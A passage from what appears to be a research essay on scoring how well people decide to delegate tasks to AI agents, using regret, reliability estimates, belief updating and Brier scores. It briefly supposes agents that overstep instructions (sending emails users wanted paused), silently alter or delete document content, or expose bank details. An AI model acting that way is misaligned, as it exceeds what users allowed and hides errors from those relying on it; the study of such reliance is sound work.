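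It is less certain whether these results apply to real delegation. The benchmark includes only reversible edits to documents, and its instructions never need clarification. Nobody checks the work between edits, so the losses are worse than a careful user would see. On the other hand, real documents and projects can be longer. When Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for editing files and running code, the models' final scores fell by about six points on average. A better-designed agent might do well with the same models. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026, emphasizes that the benchmark is a stress test and doesn't measure task success or outcomes for users. It also says that commercial systems can reduce the losses by checking their own work.

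Nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for the models released since. Results on other office work suggest that documents remain difficult. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, an undated page from a data vendor, lists scores on a test of professional spreadsheet work, including 38.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 30.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 22.9% for GPT-6 Astra. That test measures whether models reach the right answer, so it doesn't measure whether they damage fewer documents than earlier models did.

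### Silent errors and what users learn

Users learn how reliable an agent is mainly from the failures they notice. Laban and colleagues describe the errors in their tests as silent, because nothing alerts the user that the document has changed. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. A missing ledger page is probably easier to spot than a wrong amount in an otherwise normal row.

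If a user notices a share *s* of the agent's failures, then:

Apparent reliability = 1 − (1 − task reliability) × *s*

If an agent succeeded at a task 62% of the time and its user noticed a quarter of the failures, it would appear to her to be about 90% reliable. More experience wouldn't correct this impression, because she would keep missing the same share of failures.

The same errors affect researchers who measure success by customers' ratings or the absence of complaints. These researchers would also get the 90% figure. DELEGATE-52 had no human participants, so it can't show what share of its errors people would notice. To estimate *s*, researchers could give users finished documents with planted errors. They would also have to allow for errors that are found late, such as a wrong amount that an accountant finds at the end of the year.

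### When the model changes

A reliability estimate applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Laban and colleagues tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 released 16 months apart, which scored 14.7 and 71.5. A user who concluded from using the older model that AI ruins documents would have relied too little on the newer one in some fields. A newer model can also do worse, as GPT 5 scored slightly below GPT 4.1.

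Published estimates also go out of date quickly. According to Android Developers (2026), Google archived GPT 5.3 Codex and several other models on its Android programming benchmark on 9 June 2026. On 8 July it added Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and others, archived more models and moved to new testing software. Changing the software can affect scores, so researchers should record the software and settings as well as the model.

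One way to handle old evidence is to reduce its weight over time. In Azevedo's model, new results arrive at a rate *a*, old ones lose relevance at a rate *b*, and the estimate settles at:

Estimate = (*a* × true success rate + *b* × starting assumption) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

In the masking example, the agent's true success rate is 80%, but this formula gives 66.7% with *a* at 10, *b* at 2 and a starting assumption of zero. A starting assumption of 50% would give 75%. The estimate therefore stays too low even if the agent never changes. A low estimate may suit a company deciding how much to let an agent do, but a researcher who used the 66.7% to score users would label some of them over-reliant when they had delegated sensibly.

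If researchers know when the model changed, they can start a new estimate at that date and give the old results little weight. They can also rerun a fixed set of tasks after each update, though a small set will reveal only large changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reliability from 90% to 80%, researchers would need about 200 runs of each version.

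## Scoring the decision to delegate

Once researchers have estimated how reliable an agent is on a task, they can compare the expected value of delegating the task with that of the user's other options. Expected value is the average payoff of a choice if the user made it many times. Scoring the decision this way penalises both over-reliance and under-reliance, and it doesn't require the user to give her own answer first.

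### Three options and two thresholds

Suppose a correct booking is worth 100 points to the traveller, and an error she doesn't notice costs her 200. Booking the trip herself takes effort worth 40 points and always succeeds. Checking the agent's booking costs 15 points and catches 80% of errors, and she then redoes the booking herself for another 40. If *p* is the agent's task reliability:

Do it herself = 100 − 40 = 60

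Delegate and check = 85*p* + (1 − *p*) × [0.8 × (100 − 15 − 40) + 0.2 × (−200 − 15)] = 92*p* − 7

Delegate unchecked = 100*p* − 200(1 − *p*) = 300*p* − 200

| Task reliability | Do it herself | Delegate and check | Delegate unchecked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60 | 48.2 | −20 | Do it herself |
| 0.80 | 60 | 66.6 | 40 | Delegate and check |
| 0.95 | 60 | 80.4 | 85 | Delegate unchecked |

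The best choice changes where two of the formulas give the same value. She should book the trip herself if *p* is below about 0.73, delegate and check between 0.73 and 0.93, and delegate without checking above 0.93.

Regret measures how much a choice loses:

Regret = expected value of the best option − expected value of the chosen option

If the agent is 80% reliable and she delegates without checking, her regret is 66.6 − 40 = 26.6, which is over-reliance. Booking the trip herself when the agent is 95% reliable is under-reliance, with a regret of 85 − 60 = 25. Checking the 95% reliable agent is also under-reliance, but her regret is only 4.6. A simple count of wrong choices would score checking that agent the same as booking the trip herself.

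Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, score language models that work with unreliable partners. They also report a normalised version, which divides regret by the gap between the best and worst options so that tasks with different payoffs are easier to combine. But the worst option then always scores 1, however much it loses. Delegating unchecked would score 1 at a reliability of 0.80, where it loses 26.6 points, and also at 0.60, where it loses 80.

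Uncertainty about *p* can make it impossible to say which choice was best. After 18 successes in 20 test runs, for example, the 95% interval for *p* runs from about 70% to 97%, and each of the three choices is best somewhere in that range. Within the interval, the traveller's regret could reach 50 points if she delegates unchecked and 31 if she books the trip herself, but it stays below 9 if she delegates and checks.

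### How the stakes move the thresholds

If an unnoticed error costs *L* points instead of 200, the thresholds become:

Delegate and check from *p* = (27 + 0.2*L*) ÷ (52 + 0.2*L*)

Delegate unchecked from *p* = (33 + 0.8*L*) ÷ (48 + 0.8*L*)

| Cost of an unnoticed error | Delegate and check from | Delegate unchecked from |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.982 |
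| 10,000 | 0.988 | 0.998 |

If an agent books 98% of simple flights correctly, the traveller should accept its booking unchecked when an error loses her 200 points, check the booking when an error loses her 1,000, and book the flight herself when an error loses her 10,000.

The thresholds also depend on the user's abilities. If the traveller gets only 95% of bookings right, including those she redoes, booking a trip herself is worth 45 points instead of 60. Delegating with a check then becomes worthwhile at a reliability of 0.62.

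A catch rate of 80% may be optimistic. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught 54% of the agent's wrong answers. At that rate, checking is the best choice only if the agent's reliability is between 0.84 and 0.89. At the 13.6% detection rate in Anthropic's experiment with a planted command, checking is never the best choice. The traveller should then book the trip herself if the agent's reliability is below 0.87 and delegate without checking if it is higher.

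### Delegating too often or picking the wrong tasks

Guo and colleagues explain a user's total regret by dividing it into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Their framework covers single recommendations, but the arithmetic also works for delegation.

Suppose Eva and Finn each have ten trips to book and can't check the agent's work. The agent is 95% reliable on five of the trips and 60% reliable on the other five. A trip is worth 60 points if they book it themselves. If they delegate it, it is worth 85 points if the agent succeeds and −20 if it fails. Eva delegates three of the reliable trips and two of the unreliable ones. Finn delegates all five reliable trips and two unreliable ones.

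| Average points per trip | Eva | Finn |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: the better of always delegating and never delegating | 60 | 60 |
| Benchmark: delegating only the five reliable trips | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Best possible result with the user's own number of delegations | 72.5 | 56.5 |
| Actual result | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| Reliance loss (second row − third row) | 0 | 16 |
| Discrimination loss (third row − fourth row) | 21 | 0 |

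Eva delegates the right number of trips but picks some of the wrong ones. Finn picks the best trips first but delegates too many. Finn might only need to be told that the agent fails more often than he thinks, whereas Eva needs help recognising which trips the agent can handle.

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 12.5 points here. Eva's total loss is then 1.68 and Finn's is 1.28. A total above 1 means the person did worse than the baseline, so both would have done better by never delegating.

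Guo and colleagues applied this method to three earlier experiments, and it changed the interpretation of some results. In one experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from a law school admission test and advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations didn't improve results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

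In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Always following the AI would have beaten the participants in every condition, and even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' judgments, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Having them make a prediction before seeing the AI's prediction reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss.

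The discrimination losses are probably too high. Nearly every case in these experiments was unique, so the main analysis assumed that the ideal decision-maker knew which answer would turn out to be right. No participant could have known that, so the loss includes bad luck as well as bad judgment. Guo and colleagues say that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases, which gives a more realistic benchmark. For delegation, researchers can group tasks by kind and use the agent's success rate on each kind.

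### What the user could have known

Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, model a user who can't see everything that affects an agent's performance. They define a category as a set of cases that look the same to her. She has to make the same choice for every case in a category, so she delegates if the agent's expected loss across the category is lower than her own. Even if she chooses as well as possible, she will delegate some cases she should have kept and keep some she should have delegated.

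For example, suppose the airline now uses its redesigned booking page for one flight in ten, and the agent is 50% reliable on those flights and 98% reliable on the rest. If the traveller can't tell which page a flight uses, all flights belong to one category for her, with an average reliability of 93.2%. Her best choice is then to delegate without checking, which scores 79.6 points, compared with 78.7 for checking.

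If she delegates a flight on the redesigned page and the agent gets it wrong, her regret depends on the standard.

| Standard | Expected value of her choice | Value of the best option | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she could know (93.2% reliable) | 79.6 | 79.6 | 0 |
| True reliability (50%) | −50 | 60 | 110 |
| Outcome (the booking was wrong) | −200 | 60 | 260 |

Researchers should use the first row to judge the traveller, while the second is useful for judging the interface. Her regret by true reliability is 110 points on a tenth of flights and zero on the rest, an average of 11 points per flight. A warning that identified redesigned pages would therefore be worth 11 points per flight to her.

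The model also shows that the agent with the lowest average error isn't always the best one to delegate to. In one example, Greenwood and colleagues use 16 equally likely cases, each with a correct number that the person or agent must estimate, such as the most to pay for an item. An agent designed for all 16 cases has an average squared error of 202 alone and 54.5 when paired with a person who delegates sensibly. The best agent for the team ignores four cases that the person can always get right. Its error alone is higher, at 268, but the team's error falls to 5.3. A reliability estimate should therefore cover the tasks that users delegate.

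Greenwood and colleagues assume that the user knows whether she or the agent does better in each category. They suggest that she could learn this from experience or from other users, but don't study how well people learn it.

### Quiz teams that muted their AI

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both delegation and the acceptance of advice in the same people. In 24 quiz matches, 23 experienced players teamed with 16 AI agents.

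On some questions, any human or AI player could interrupt to answer. A correct answer earned ten points, while a wrong interruption lost five and barred the whole team from that question. Nobody could review an AI's answer before the AI gave it, but a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. On other questions, the humans agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs, and then chose a final answer.

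Gor and colleagues report 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt a suggestion. But their appendix gives 387 as the number of responses to the questions that players could interrupt and lists only about 150 decisions to mute an AI.

The value of delegating depends on what the person would have done otherwise. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active, even though the AIs were wrong only 29.4% of the time and so gained about 5.6 points per answer on average. Humans were wrong only 20.0% of the time, and an AI that interrupted with a wrong answer took away the humans' chance to respond.

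The eight teams made 9% of their muting decisions at the best possible moment, 73% too late and 18% too early. Yet they achieved 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every question and answer in advance. The teams therefore look poor at delegation when scored on perfect timing but good when scored on points. Some of the remaining 21% was unavoidable, because no team had that advance knowledge.

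These figures are estimates, since nobody knows whether a human would have answered correctly if the AI hadn't interrupted. The paper also reports that muting came an average of 3.4 questions too early, which doesn't fit its other figures. If 18% of decisions were early by an average of 9.8 questions and the rest were on time or late, the overall average could be at most 1.8 questions early.

For adoption, the paper reports that teams under-relied in 3.9% of cases and over-relied in 1.7%. By its formulas, a team under-relies if its first answer is wrong, an AI offers the right one and the team doesn't switch. It over-relies if its first answer is right, at least one AI is wrong and the team switches.

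Both rates are doubtful because of their denominators, 998 and 666. These add up to 1,664, but the dataset has only 1,440 decisions, and no decision can belong to both groups. The 666 also include at least 359 cases in which both AIs agreed with a team that was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. Excluding those cases would raise the over-reliance rate to at least 3.6%.

Teams made far more errors in some situations than in others. When neither AI supported a team's correct answer, the team abandoned it in 12.9% of 62 cases. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team kept the wrong answer in 64.5% of 31 cases. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the second figure is wide, from about 47% to 79%.

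The results don't show whether people were better at delegating or at judging advice, because one set of errors concerns timing and the other concerns changes of answer. Researchers could compare the two sets by calculating the points lost through each. The experiment covered single answers by quiz experts, so its error rates may not apply to people who delegate long workflows.

### Measuring what users believe

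A user can have high regret because she is wrong about the agent's reliability or because she acts against what she believes. Suppose two users delegate to an agent that is 80% reliable without checking its work. One thinks it is 95% reliable, so she makes the best choice given her belief. The other knows it is 80% reliable but still doesn't check. Both have a regret of 26.6, but only the first would benefit from better information about the agent.

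*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the first kind of mistake. In the model, a worker decides how much to rely on the AI based on what she believes its success rate is, but the quality of the work depends on the true rate. Overestimating the rate can lead her to rely on the AI too much, and underestimating it leads her to do more of the work herself.

Researchers can only find out which mistake people make by asking about their beliefs. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) did this with 240 people and a simulated assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about images. Participants did ten trials of each task in random order. On each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw its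 answer and the correct one.

After every trial, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right on the next one. Before each task, they also said what they would believe if its next answer were right and if it were wrong. These two answers measure how firmly someone holds her initial belief. If she starts at 70% and says she would move to 73% after a correct answer and 63% after a wrong one, she is treating her initial belief as if it came from nine earlier observations.

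Biswas and colleagues used this to calculate how far she should move after each trial according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability:

Normative change = (outcome − current normative belief) ÷ (*n*₀ + *t*)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *n*₀ is how many earlier observations her initial belief counts as, and *t* is the trial number. If the AI gets the first trial wrong, the change is (0 − 0.70) ÷ (9 + 1), or −7 percentage points.

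Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula prescribed (a ratio of 0.52, with a 95% interval from about 0.40 to 0.64). On average, someone who should have dropped from 70% to 63% would have stopped at about 66%. The 0.52 estimate uses 3,430 of the 7,200 trials, but looser inclusion rules gave similar results, from 0.47 to 0.49.

Part of the gap may come from measurement error. People rarely know exactly how they would react to a future answer, so *n*₀ is imprecise, and noise in a predictor usually makes its effect look smaller. Biswas and colleagues interpret the gap as real caution, which fits older research on how people update their beliefs.

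Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider it rational to reset completely between tasks, but participants used the same assistant throughout, and it is reasonable to expect a system that is good at one task to be somewhat better at others.

Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy predicted delegation, but not strongly. In the model that included both belief and self-confidence, someone with a 50% chance of delegating would have about a 55% chance if she thought the AI ten points more accurate, and about a 46% chance if she were ten points more confident in herself. The self-confidence result contradicts the paper's introduction, which says that confidence made no difference once beliefs were taken into account. A person who cared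 only about correct answers would delegate whenever she thought the AI more likely to be right than she was. The weak effects suggest that many participants didn't follow this rule closely, although people may also use the belief and confidence scales differently.

Participants saw the correct answer after every trial. People who delegate long workflows often never learn about the agent's errors, so their beliefs about its reliability may be less accurate.

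### Scoring beliefs with the Brier score

The Brier score measures how close stated probabilities come to what happens:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is again 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and lower scores are better. If a user says that the agent has a 90% chance of success, she scores 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. For an agent with reliability *p* and a user who states a belief *b*, the expected score is:

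Expected Brier score = (*b* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is the error in her belief. It is zero when *b* equals *p*, so she gets the best expected score by stating the agent's true reliability. The second part comes from the agent's unpredictability, and she can reduce it only if she can tell which tasks the agent will fail.

The second part makes raw Brier scores misleading when agents or tasks differ. Suppose a participant in Biswas and colleagues' experiment had said 60% on every trial.

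| Task | True reliability | Expected Brier score | Error in belief, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Travel | 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Images | 90% | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Her score is best for images, even though her belief about the agent's reliability is off by 30 points there and exactly right for travel. Researchers who know the true reliability can avoid this problem by reporting only the error in her belief.

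A user's belief score doesn't determine how good their decisions are. Suppose two users each misjudge an agent's reliability by 15 percentage points. With the original payoffs, a user who thinks a 90% reliable agent is 75% reliable will delegate and check, which is still the best choice. A user who thinks an 80% reliable agent is 95% reliable will skip the check and lose 26.6 points.

Asking participants about their beliefs may change how they delegate, just as asking for a first answer can, so researchers could put the belief question to only some of them.

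### Whose values

One objection to the score is that the payoffs are subjective. A traveller giving the main talk at a conference will mind arriving in the wrong week far more than someone who planned to skip most of it. In an experiment, researchers can set the payoffs by paying participants according to the points. Outside the laboratory, they can ask users how much an error would matter to them, or infer the payoffs from their choices.

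For example, if an agent is 95% reliable, delegating without checking is best when an unnoticed error loses fewer than 315 points. Delegating and checking is best between 315 and 2,240 points, and doing the task oneself is best above that. A traveller who books her own trip is therefore under-relying on the agent unless the harm from an error would be more than 22 times the value of a correct booking. Researchers may agree that such a large loss is implausible for a ticket she can change for free, even if they can't agree on the exact size of the loss.

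People may also care about how the agent reached a result. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), some students using a general-purpose agent wanted it to pause before sending an email, even though they had asked it to send one. Such "delegation regret" about an agent that oversteps is different from regret measured as lost expected value, but the score can include it. If the agent oversteps in 20% of runs and the traveller minds this as much as losing 50 points, the score for delegating without a check at 95% reliability falls from 85 points to 75. A check that prevented the overstepping would then be worthwhile, because the score with it would be 80.4.

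A general desire for control is harder to score. Greenwood and colleagues suggest modelling it as a behavioural bias, so that people delegate only if the agent is better by some margin. If it is a bias, researchers should count the lost value as under-reliance. But if the traveller enjoys planning her trips, her payoff should include that pleasure, and booking them herself may be the best choice. Asking whether she would still want to do the work after seeing what she gave up by not delegating might help to distinguish bias from enjoyment.

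The agent's priorities may also differ from the user's. For example, it may prefer cheap fares while she prefers short journeys. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that delegating every kind of decision to such an agent is rational only if its values nearly match hers. Delegating particular kinds of decision can be rational even if their values differ moderately, provided the agent is accurate enough or can do enough that she can't. This is another reason to score each kind of task separately.

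At work, the person who delegates may not bear the losses from errors. Suppose an employee saves the full 40 points of effort by delegating, but loses only 20 of the 200 points from an unnoticed error, and her employer loses the rest. By her own values, she should stop checking once the agent is 77% reliable. If she delegates unchecked to an agent that is 80% reliable, her regret is zero by those values and 26.6 when the employer's losses count too. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* calls a related result "rational over-delegation", and finds it even when workers know the AI's true success rate. Making the employee more accountable for errors might solve this problem, but better information wouldn't.

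### Saving effort and learning about the agent

Some people delegate because they are tired or busy. The score accounts for this in the effort of doing the task. If the traveller is so busy that booking a trip takes 80 points of effort instead of 40, delegating with a check becomes worthwhile at a reliability of 0.48 instead of 0.73. Researchers who use the same effort value for everyone will call some sensible choices over-reliance.

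Others delegate to find out what an agent can do, and a score based on one task can penalise them unfairly. Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 60% chance that an agent can always book flights on a certain airline correctly and a 40% chance that it never can. She can find out which is true by delegating one trip. If only that trip counts, she should book the flight herself, because that is worth 60 points and delegating with a check is worth 48.2.

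If she has two trips to book, she does better on average by trying the agent on the first. Afterwards she will know whether to delegate the second trip for 100 points or book it herself for 60, so the second trip is worth 84 points on average. The two trips are then worth 48.2 + 84 = 132.2 points, compared with 120 if she books both herself. Trying the agent therefore has a regret of 11.8 points when researchers score only the first trip, but none when they score both.

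Chu and Huang's measure of regret includes these later effects. They gave seven language models scenarios with three decisions each and calculated the loss from each choice, assuming the model would choose perfectly afterwards. In one scenario, six of the models accepted a loss of 0.30 to test a source, although the information would reduce later losses by only 0.046. Testing a source to learn about it is therefore not always worthwhile. The study tested language models, so it doesn't show how often people make this mistake.

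Users who delegate too little may not learn what an agent can do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) considers users who delegate a task only when they have strong evidence that the AI will be accurate enough. They delegate less than they would if they knew its true accuracy, and what they learn depends on what they have already delegated. For example, a user who never tries the agent on rail tours may keep booking them herself long after the agent has become good at booking them.

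### Rare disasters

Rare disasters can also make a study's average payoff misleading, whether or not any occur in its sample. Suppose an agent is 95% reliable, but one unchecked run in 1,000 also leads to a loss of 100,000 points, perhaps because the agent exposes the traveller's bank details. This reduces the value of delegating unchecked from 85 points to −15. In a study of 500 runs, there would be a 61% chance that no disaster occurred, and the estimated value would then be about 85. If one disaster occurred, the estimate would be about −115.

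Collecting more data is rarely practical. If checks catch 80% of disasters, delegating without checks is better only if disasters happen in fewer than about one run in 17,000. When researchers see no disasters in *n* runs, the upper 95% limit for the disaster rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so they would need about 52,000 runs without a disaster to show that the rate is that low.

Researchers should therefore calculate the expected value for several assumed disaster rates and report whether the best choice changes. They should also record whether the user limited the possible damage. If the traveller gives the agent a payment card whose limit caps the worst loss at 1,000 points, a disaster in one run in 1,000 lowers the expected value by one point per run, and delegating without checking is still her best choice.
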